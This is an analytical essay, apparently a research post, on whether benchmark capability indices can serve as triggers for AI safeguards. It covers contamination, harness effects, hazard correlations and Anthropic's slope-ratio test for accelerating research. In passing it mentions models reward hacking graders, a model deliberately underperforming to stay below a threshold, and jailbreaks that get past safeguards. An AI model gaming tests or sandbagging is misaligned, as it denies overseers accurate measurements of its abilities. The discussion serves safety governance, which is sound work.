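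Zhu then tested whether each anchor behaved differently for models of equal overall capability released in different years. Six of the nine anchors that could be tested did. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but it changed the distances between models much more. Using the same model and price data, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year on the full scale and about 32% a year without the six anchors.

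Those figures treat each model's estimated capability as exact. When Zhu accounted for measurement error using a method chosen in advance, the difference was smaller and could have been zero. The average capability gain over the period also barely changed, so the full range of the scale was more stable than the distances within it. Still, the result suggests that a developer should be more confident in a rule such as "at least as capable as this named model" than one such as "ten points above this named model".

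### Whether human working time is a better scale

Time horizons seem to avoid some of these linking problems, because how long a task takes a skilled person doesn't depend on which models attempt it, but distances on this scale are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks, without assuming that every doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

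The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates them from successful attempts and treats the average as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a published horizon of 24 hours might have a real one of 10 to 55 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests that a trigger based on the published figures would activate late.

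The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these analyses. An error that inflates every task's length by the same proportion also inflates every model's horizon by that proportion, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. But on this evidence, the level of a time horizon is less reliable than its trend, which is a problem for triggers set at a fixed number of hours.

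### What contamination does to the index

How much contamination changes an index depends on how many benchmarks it affects.

Suppose a model with a true capability of 150 takes five benchmarks. All have a difficulty of 150, a slope of 0.1 and the same noise level, so the model should score 50% on each.

| Invented case | Scores | Index | Largest gap between actual and expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
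| No contamination | 50% on all five | 150.0 | None |
| One leaked benchmark | 80% on one, 50% on four | 152.4 | 24 percentage points |
| Slight inflation everywhere | 56% on all five | 152.4 | None |

An index protects fairly well against a single leaked benchmark. The score of 80% would by itself imply an index of almost 164, but the four clean benchmarks bring this down to 152.4, and nineteen would bring it down to 150.6. The leak is also visible, because the model's index predicts a score of only 56% on that benchmark. The next time the index is refitted, a gap this large will make the leaked benchmark look noisy and so reduce its weight.

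It offers no such protection in the third case. Every score exactly matches an index of 152.4, so there is no discrepancy to investigate. In an item response model, capability is whatever raises a model's scores across benchmarks. If a developer trains on large amounts of material that resembles many benchmarks at once, the resulting gain counts as capability, and no calculation on those same scores can distinguish the two.

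In both contaminated cases the trigger fires early, by 2.4 points here, or about two months of frontier progress. Contamination can also make a trigger fire late for models that haven't seen the questions. Suppose a benchmark's true difficulty is 150, but almost every model in the data has seen enough of the questions to perform as if its capability were 10 points higher. The fitted difficulty is then 140. If a developer keeps the questions out of its training data and builds a model with a capability of 150, that model scores 50% and appears on this benchmark to be at 140, below equally capable models that have seen the questions.

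### Training aimed at benchmarks

A developer can also raise a model's scores by training it on tasks that resemble the test questions, without using the questions themselves. Whether this makes an index misleading depends on how widely the gain carries over to other tasks. A model trained on thousands of programming problems may be better at programming in general, but it may also have learned habits that help only with problems in one format.

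The coding test SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to separate these effects. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis that found scores increasingly reflected training on the software projects that supplied the questions, rather than general coding ability. It also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A trigger that relied on this benchmark could fire early because that training inflates scores, or late because the faulty checks lower them.

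A model can also get a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses this in connection with tests of the model's research ability. A model that reward hacks hasn't done the task, although finding the flaw may take considerable skill. Unless the testers notice, the inflated score triggers safeguards early.

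### How much inflation there is

Contamination is hard to measure because nobody has an uncontaminated copy of the same model for comparison. One alternative is to compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication, since the earlier ones can't have trained on it. Zhu planned to do this, but seven of the ten anchor benchmarks were older than nearly every model in the data, so there were almost no earlier models to compare with the later ones.

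This is why Zhu compared models by year of release instead. Six of nine anchors failed that test, which is consistent with widespread contamination but doesn't prove it. Training methods also differ between years, and a shift towards reasoning models, for example, could raise scores on maths benchmarks more than on others without any leak. The anchors that passed may also be contaminated, if models from every year were trained on them to a similar extent.

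Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous questions. The affected benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average. Older tests have had more time to leak, and researchers have had more time to find their faults, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saturation comes from contamination.

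Developers can check for contamination in ways that outsiders can't, because they have the training data. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes separate contamination analyses for the SWE-bench coding tests and for two benchmarks involving images, CharXiv Reasoning and MMMU-Pro. A trigger could require such an analysis for every benchmark that strongly affects the index. The developer would still have to decide how closely a training document must resemble a test question for the question to count as contaminated. If the index score is close to the trigger's threshold, that decision could determine whether the safeguard applies.

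### Private and fresh tests

Artificial Analysis now protects most of its Intelligence Index by keeping the questions or answers secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone.

That result is weak evidence on whether secrecy prevents contamination. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Secrecy is also meant to keep scores accurate, so a private benchmark can still become saturated when models get good at its tasks.

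Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. A tester also has to send the questions to the model, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives them. A private test is therefore safest the first time anyone uses it, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the questions.

Fresh tests avoid contamination. Annual competitions supply new questions, and Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes results on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. But a fresh test's difficulty and slope have to be estimated by running older models on it, and with only a few models, those estimates will be poor. The long-lived benchmarks that connect the scale best are also the most likely to have leaked, so developers face a tradeoff between contamination and linking error.

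Real work is another source of fresh tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has similarly reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which were easier to do and to check.

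These results don't establish that the benchmark scores are inflated. An ECI of 165 doesn't imply that a model can do an Epoch AI employee's job, so a model can earn that score and still fail at the job. The real tasks may also be harder than the benchmark questions. A better check would be to give the same new tasks to models released in different years. If the newest models led the older ones by less than the index predicts, that would suggest that inflation had grown over time, although the new tasks might also draw on different skills. An index trigger could include a check like this, with a promise to investigate if the two results differ by more than a few points.

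### Test conditions

A benchmark score also depends on how the test is run. The tester chooses how long the model may think, which tools it can use, and which harness to run it in. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, passes its commands to the tools, and keeps track of what it has done.

GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one. On the standard setup, it was behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score would reverse the order.

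The effect on an index could be large. If the benchmark's slope is 0.6 and the analyst replaces 100% with 99.9%, as Epoch AI does, the two setups imply levels about 10 points apart, which is more than eight months of frontier progress. Other benchmarks would reduce the difference in a full index, but a good harness may raise scores on many of them too.

Testing with a weak harness would make a trigger fire late, so the developer should use the strongest one available. But if developers put more effort into harnesses every year and nobody retests the old models, part of the apparent growth in capability comes from better harnesses. This especially affects a rate trigger, which could fire early even though the models were improving at the same pace as before.

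A better harness can also push a model across the line after its release. Suppose a model scores 157 with its developer's best harness, and six months later an outside programmer publishes one that raises the score to 161. The model's parameters haven't changed, but people can now do more with it. A commitment that applies only when a new model finishes training would not cover this, so the developer would need to retest its existing models from time to time.

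Tools can also inflate scores. A model with web access might find a benchmark's answers online during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. Anthropic used a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, which it includes among its tests of search ability. A blocklist that is too short lets the model look up answers, so the trigger fires early. Blocking ordinary reference material as well makes the score too low, and the trigger fires late.

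### When a high score becomes expensive

A developer seeking a high public ranking would choose the best harness, allow plenty of thinking time and train on tasks that resemble the tests. Once a safeguard depends on the same index, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to score lower. It could use the standard harness for comparability, limit thinking time to what customers normally pay for, and remove every question that might be contaminated. These choices are all easy to defend, and together they could lower the index by several points. A model could also underperform deliberately, which would make the trigger fire late or not at all.

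Past benchmark inflation is therefore a poor guide to the errors to expect from a trigger. The main worry so far has been that scores are too high, which would cause false alarms, but once a commitment is in place, the worry with developers near the threshold is that their scores are too low.

Commercial pressure limits this to some extent, because developers still want to advertise strong results. A company that had published a score of 85% on a coding benchmark could hardly use 70% on the same benchmark to show that its model was below the threshold. A commitment could explicitly require the developer to use the highest score that it or any credible tester has published for the model. Epoch AI already does something similar by taking the best result across settings.

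This safeguard is weakest for models that a developer uses only internally, which include the models most likely to be speeding up its own research. The developer has no need to advertise these models, and outsiders usually can't test them, so there may be no higher published score to compare with the one the developer reports.

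## Whether an index level corresponds to a particular hazard

Suppose a developer had an index free of these measurement problems, with an exact score for every model. It would still need to know what a model at 155 could do for someone planning a cyberattack or trying to grow a pathogen. A link between the index and a hazard could mean any of three things:

- **Correlation:** models with a higher index tend to do better on tests of the hazard.
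- **Level:** models at a given index, say 155, can do a particular dangerous thing, and models well below it can't.
- **Forecast:** the relation between index and hazard in past models will hold for the next one.

Most of the published evidence concerns correlation, but a trigger also depends on the level and the forecast.

### Correlations with hazard tests

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared language models' general capability with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 87.5% for biology, 86.0% for cybersecurity and 81.1% for chemistry. (The paper reports them as negative because it inverts the scores, so that higher means less hazardous knowledge.) Training compute correlated with the scores about as strongly, at 91.1%, 85.7% and 83.0% in the same order, so on this evidence an index had no advantage over a compute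 threshold. However, the models tested predate reasoning models, and reinforcement learning has since made compute and loss worse predictors of ability.

Even with a correlation of 87.5%, the typical error in predicting the hazard score is about half that score's standard deviation. WMDP also tests only a model's knowledge. Someone who wants to misuse the model has to get it to provide that knowledge, and the same paper found that general capability is a poor predictor of how hard this is. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) ranged from −28% to −43% across three kinds of jailbreak, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

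*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately measured hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to repeated manipulation, and the usability of answers obtained when manipulation succeeded. It covered 12 commercial models released over 41 months and used item response theory to score their knowledge. The correlations among the three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. With 12 models, even 0.56 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.86, so this is weak evidence that the measures are unrelated. The trends over time are stronger evidence, because knowledge rose within every model family while resistance to manipulation improved in only some.

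For cyberattacks, the link to general capability looks fairly regular. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that models' success at attacking a simulated network rises log-linearly with their capability. It describes models' help with biological weapons as more ambiguous and uneven, with different patterns at different stages of the work.

The correlation between the ECI and METR's time horizons (R² of 0.85 in the test by Ho and colleagues) is also more relevant to cyber than to biology. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the underlying tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The same models can have very different horizons in other domains. METR (2026) found similar horizons for maths, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

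### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is the most detailed public account of one model's results on several hazards. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the model's index at about 161 on Anthropic's scale, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, based on values read off Anthropic's chart.

Anthropic's conclusions differed by hazard. It considered the model's cyber abilities dangerous enough to justify limiting access to selected partners working on defence. It applied its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, though it said it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed the threshold for them. It concluded that the model had not passed the thresholds for novel biological weapons or for automated AI research.

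An index trigger could still work despite different verdicts at one index level, because a developer could set one threshold for cyberattacks at 158 and another for novel pathogens at 175. But those thresholds would remain appropriate only if each hazard rose predictably with the index, and a comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests that the hazards don't rise together.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Implied slope per index point |
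|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known software vulnerabilities) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the slope that an item response curve would need to produce each change over eight index points. The slope for CyberGym is two to seven times as steep as those for the virology tests. Four comparisons between two models can't establish any of these slopes precisely, but the pattern matches Anthropic's other results.

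In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 had exploited vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a simplified version of the browser with some of its defences removed. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in every attempt.

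The index tracked results in biology much less clearly. In one trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted errors that would make the procedure fail. The group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors out of a possible 18, and the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But an earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5, which scores lower on the index, did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6. That group had four days instead of three, and each group had only 10 or 12 people, so the reversal may mean little. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

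Even within cybersecurity, no single index level separates dangerous models from safe ones. Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended company network, but it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control network. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs).

In AI research, the model passed Anthropic's 8-hour mark on every task with an open-ended score, and passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had a 40-hour mark. Anthropic still concluded, mainly from using the model in its own work, that the model wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers.

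The Mythos Preview case partly supports an index trigger. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict the model, and the policy's threshold table has no row for ordinary cyberattacks. A rule requiring a broad review after any large rise in the index would have applied to the model even if no one had listed the relevant hazard in advance.

### Hazards that change while the score stays the same

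The index measures a model as its testers ran it, but people can make the model more or less dangerous without changing its published score.

A better harness can lift a model above a higher-ranked one on a particular task. Anthropic asks models to speed up a program that runs on AI chips, and treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup and Mythos Preview, which is eight points higher on the index, achieved 399-fold. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. If the same happened on a hazardous task, a trigger set between the two models' index scores would miss the lower-ranked model with the better harness, even though that combination would be more dangerous than the higher-ranked model with the standard one.

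The hazard a model poses also depends on how much its user spends. External testers of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities found that its performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and produce. A government with a large budget could set a higher limit.

Training can raise or lower a model's hazardous knowledge without much change in its general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method for removing hazardous knowledge that lowered a model's WMDP score while leaving most of its general capability intact. Two models could therefore have the same index even if only one contained much knowledge of pathogens. More worryingly, someone with access to a model's parameters could add hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on hazardous material, so the paper recommends also testing models after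 adversarial fine-tuning. This matters most when a developer releases the parameters publicly or a thief copies them.

Specialised biology models are the clearest example of a hazard that a general index can't detect. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences can't write software or sit a maths exam. Under Epoch AI's rule it would have no ECI, because it would lack four scores in the informative range. It might still be able to design a dangerous sequence or predict how virulent a pathogen would be. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that developers test for these abilities, among others, before release. An index trigger wouldn't cover such models however low the developer set the threshold, so other rules would have to.

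### Converting index points into hours of work

Tying an index level to something outside the benchmarks can make it more meaningful. Nguyen and Fithian describe how to do this in their re-analysis of METR's time horizons. The analyst first estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty, as in any item response model, and then estimates how difficulty rises with some outside measure, such as the time a person needs for the task. The analyst can then find the value of that measure at which a given model has an even chance of success. If f converts human time into difficulty on the capability scale, a model with capability C has a time horizon of f⁻¹(C).

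A developer could do the same with hazardous tasks, perhaps using the years of training a person needs to do each one unaided. But the conversion works only if the outside measure predicts how hard the tasks are for AI. The time a task takes a human predicts this well for METR's software tasks, but predicted it poorly when METR tried it on video understanding. METR also points to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, where OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

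The time horizon inferred from a rise in the index can depend heavily on how the rise is converted, as the jump to Mythos Preview shows. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours and estimated that the index had risen by about 8.6 months' worth of normal progress. With time horizons doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours. But the article's reading of the chart is a rise of eight points, which is only about six months of progress at the earlier rate and would give 49 hours. Epoch AI's original rule of thumb of five index points per doubling would give 36 hours.

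All three answers are longer than METR's longest tasks, which take up to 30 hours according to Nguyen and Fithian. Nobody has measured how human time relates to difficulty for AI beyond that point. The relation could flatten out, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steeper.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' ECI scores to estimate the length of task they should complete with 80% success, then compared these estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported from internal use of the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a 33-fold error is about 25 index points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

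Naam also converted the ECI of the overall frontier on September 1 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam acknowledges several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Such a lead might explain part of the gap at the frontier, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare estimates for the same models.

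The objection that some tasks are impossible seems stronger. Benchmark designers try to make sure every task has a solution, but real requests can depend on a missing file or on permissions the model doesn't have. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model has an 80% horizon, however capable it is. Impossible tasks would affect a comparison at 50% success much less.

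The human times may not be comparable either. METR's times are for people with little or no knowledge of the project, such as new hires, and an experienced employee might need much less time for the same task. If a company's figures assume experienced staff, some of the gap comes from this difference in experience.

How human help is counted also makes a large difference. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. Those tasks count as successes in a test of whether the AI was useful, but as failures in a test of whether it could have done the work alone.

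These replies could account for much of the gap, but they also confirm that an index level does not correspond to a fixed number of hours of real work. A more serious problem is that Naam finds the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the index-based extrapolations did. A developer could correct for a constant ratio by dividing every converted horizon by 33, but if the ratio is growing, a conversion that was right in June would have been wrong by October.

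Work inside an AI company may also be a poor proxy for a hazard. Someone attacking a computer network can try again after a failure, and usually knows at once whether the attack worked. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help less than that in practice, because a model that fails a task once tends to keep failing it. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Still, an attacker doesn't need 80% reliability, so benchmark-based horizons may be more accurate for cyberattacks than for office work. They are likely to be less accurate for biological weapons than for office work, since a failed laboratory experiment can use up weeks and scarce materials.

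### Whether the relation holds for the next model

Developers set a trigger level using data from existing models, but they always apply it to models outside that data. If the existing models were all trained in one way, a new training method could change how the index relates to the hazard.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied a similar forecasting problem. AI judges predicted models' capabilities by reading pairs of transcripts from saturated benchmarks. The researchers also tested this method on earlier periods, giving the judges only models from the preceding period as a reference. The predictions failed in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived, because judges from before that change underestimated the new models. If an index's calibration also underestimated new models, a trigger based on it would fire late.

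Predictions were most accurate for coding and cybersecurity, which is encouraging for a cyber trigger. But the historical tests in those two domains began only in late 2025, because earlier models had too few results. Nobody has tested the cyber predictions across a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

### A hypothetical calibration

A trigger can still be useful when the index is only loosely linked to the hazard, because the developer can set the threshold lower to allow for the uncertainty. The following invented numbers illustrate the drawback of a lower threshold.

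Suppose many developers each release a series of models. Each series becomes hazardous at some index level, and these levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 4. Every series gains 15 index points a year, and a safeguard is in time if it is in place before the series becomes hazardous.

| Share of series with safeguards in time | Trigger level | Average time between trigger and hazard | Trigger level if the standard deviation were 8 |
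|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150.0 | None | 150.0 |
| 80% | 146.6 | 2.7 months | 143.3 |
| 95% | 143.4 | 5.3 months | 136.8 |
| 99% | 140.7 | 7.4 months | 131.4 |

A trigger set at 150, the average index level at which the hazard appears, is too late for half of the series. Lowering it to 143.4 makes it early enough for 95% of them, but the average developer then has to apply safeguards about five months before they are needed. For one series in twenty, the safeguards are in place at least ten and a half months early. At an index of 145, about 89% of the series would have triggered the safeguards without yet being hazardous.

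Five months of extra testing may be reasonable to catch 95% of cases, but blocking legitimate biology research for that long would be much harder to justify.

The table also assumes that the index rises smoothly, but in practice it jumps from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were about eight points apart. A series that jumped from 143 to 151 would pass the trigger and the average hazard level in one step, leaving no time to prepare. Developers could reduce this problem by testing models during training, or by acting when they expect the next model to pass the trigger.

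The hardest part would be estimating the 150 and the 4. If the developer had estimated both from only five series, the uncertainty in those estimates would lower the 95% trigger to about 140.7. The developer could make the estimates only after some series had already become hazardous, and even then it would know only that each became hazardous somewhere between two releases, for example between index levels of 153 and 161. For the worst hazards, people hope never to collect such data directly. A developer would have to rely on hazard-specific evaluations instead, and any mistakes in those evaluations would carry over to the index trigger.

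### An index for one hazard

A developer might avoid some of these problems by calculating an index only from tests related to one hazard. Strength in maths then couldn't make up for weakness in cybersecurity, and a specialised biology model could get a score if the tests suited it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for concrete, task-specific benchmarks for each weapons-related hazard, with a clear statement of what each does and doesn't measure.

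Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, show how to build an index for one domain, although their domain is computer science research rather than a hazard. For most of their 48 tasks, they took the code released with a research paper, deleted the part containing the paper's main contribution, and asked AI agents to write something better. An agent passes if its code beats the original on every metric, such as speed or accuracy, and on every test case.

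The FrontierCS Capabilities Index (FCI) adapts the ECI's method. The chance that a run beats the original code on a given metric is:

P = σ(θ + u − β)

Here θ is the agent's strength, β is the difficulty of the metric, and u is how much better or worse than usual the run went. The fit also uses how far the run's overall score was above or below that of the original code, so a near miss counts for more than a run that falls far short. If every run either beats both of two metrics or misses both, the fit merges them, which avoids one form of the double counting that affects broader indices. A gain of ten FCI points multiplies the odds of beating a metric by about 2.7, and the model Kimi K2.7 scores zero.

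The human reference is this method's most useful feature for a safeguard trigger. A cyber index could compare models' results with a professional attacker's on the same systems, so that a task's difficulty would indicate how capable a model must be to match that attacker. A threshold on such an index would be easier to interpret than a score of 155 on a general index.

An index limited to one domain is less precise, however, because it draws on fewer tests. In the FCI's fit, scores typically vary by about 20 points from run to run. If an agent has an even chance of beating a metric, an ordinary good run raises that chance to 88% and an ordinary bad one lowers it to 12%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the intervals are too wide to distinguish agents unless their scores are far apart. A hazard index with this much uncertainty would need a much lower trigger than one based on precise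 scores.

Models' FCI rankings also depend on how much agents can spend on each run. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest when the budget is large, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets, though that lead depends on how Mang and colleagues priced its usage. A developer would have to set the test budget to match that of the attacker it had in mind.

Refusals also lower the score. Gemini 4 Argon's provider refused two of the model's runs, and the index counted both as failures. This is reasonable in a test of research ability, but in a hazard index it would make a capable model with strong safeguards look incapable. Anthropic avoids this by running some of its biology tests on versions of its models without safeguards, which outside testers usually can't get.

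A single number is also poorly suited to hazards with several essential steps. Suppose an attack has three such steps. One model has success rates of 90%, 90% and 10%, and another has 60% on each. The first has the higher average, 63% against 60%. But if the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack only 8% of the time, compared with 22% for the second. FrontierCS 2 partly addresses this problem by requiring an agent to beat every metric in the same run. A hazard index would need a similar rule, preferably with tests of the complete attack. Jin and colleagues go further by not combining knowledge, resistance to manipulation and the usability of harmful answers into one number, because these measures describe different stages of misuse and have different units.

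One study found that a hazard score can be good enough for ranking models but still unsuitable for setting a threshold. Its AI judge ranked results in roughly the same order as human experts, but on a 100-point scale it scored them about 24 points higher for resistance to manipulation and 18 points higher for harm. A threshold of 60 based on the experts' scores would therefore mean something quite different if applied to the AI judge's scores.

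A domain index looks feasible for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies a simulated network, TLO, that covers an attack from beginning to end, measures success directly, and isn't saturated. The paper finds no equivalent for biology. The closest are trials with human experts, which it says only Anthropic currently runs and which outsiders can't replicate. Until a better test exists, a biology index would consist mostly of written and computer-based tests, and a high score on those may not mean that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory.

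## Using the index's rate of growth as the trigger

A rate trigger makes the most sense for automated AI research. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, a developer has to show that a given index level corresponds to a dangerous ability, but with automated AI research, much of the danger is the speed of progress itself. AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then help even more, and an index that rises faster and faster would be a direct symptom of that feedback loop. Automated AI research is also the hazard for which Anthropic has come closest to using a rate trigger.

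### What Anthropic has to "observe or expect"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
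- The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, in each case without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
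- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A developer progressing at double the baseline rate makes two baseline years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, a baseline year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The policy adds that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

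This definition doesn't mention the AECI. The index is evidence on whether progress has doubled, alongside interviews, compute records and forecasts, but it can't establish why. A slope ratio of 2.5 would not meet the threshold if a larger computing budget caused it. Anthropic could also declare the threshold met at a ratio of 1.5 if it expected much faster progress soon.

The words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to meet. The version in force in April 2026 required a dramatic acceleration, such as a doubling, for reasons related to automation. Under the July version, Anthropic can act on a forecast and need only find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

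### Two lines and a ratio

To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its models' index scores, one before a chosen date (the breakpoint) and one after it. In the simplest version the lines meet at the breakpoint t₀:

before: y = a + b₁(t − t₀)

after: y = a + b₂(t − t₀)

slope ratio = b₂/b₁

Here y is the index, t is time in years, and a is the index at the breakpoint. Anthropic includes only those of its models that scored higher on the index than all its earlier ones. It then repeats the fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one.

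The early line is fairly well established, since the eight models through Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to a trend of 13.6 points a year. The late line has far fewer points. With the breakpoint at the model just before the newest, a single release determines the late slope.

### April: Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio with Claude Mythos Preview and calculated values between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The company later put the model 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it. A single jump of that size could produce most of this range of ratios even if the underlying pace never changed. The table assumes steady growth of 13.6 points a year, one jump of 5.8 points, and a later trend line that runs straight from the breakpoint to the latest model.

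| Time since the breakpoint | Growth on the old trend | Growth with the jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 6.8 points | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 27.2 points | 33.0 points | 1.2 |

A trigger set at a ratio of two would fire with a two-month window but not with a six-month one. If the jump were a one-off, the ratio would fall as later models arrived.

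Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but gave four reasons for denying that AI had doubled its pace. The first was that it had interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and found that they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.

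The second reason is that any acceleration that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope isn't evidence that Mythos Preview itself speeds up AI development. That is correct, but for the same reason the slope isn't evidence against this either.

Third, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because testing ideas also takes compute. Doubling the pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the survey figure very unlikely to be true if it means that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster. A lower figure would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion, but it would also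 show how little such surveys can be relied on. METR (2026) raised the same concern about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

Finally, early claims that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be overstated when Anthropic followed up on them. In some apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a human's plan. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

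The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. It didn't count toward the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier. Its score is consistent with a one-off jump, but this is weak evidence because Mythos models reportedly belong to a larger and more capable tier than Opus models.

### August: just under two

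Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability, a reason quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The index may also have understated one model's research ability. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of the released model Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and didn't bother to give it broad general skills. If so, a trigger based on general capability would understate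 the capabilities of the models that matter most for this hazard.

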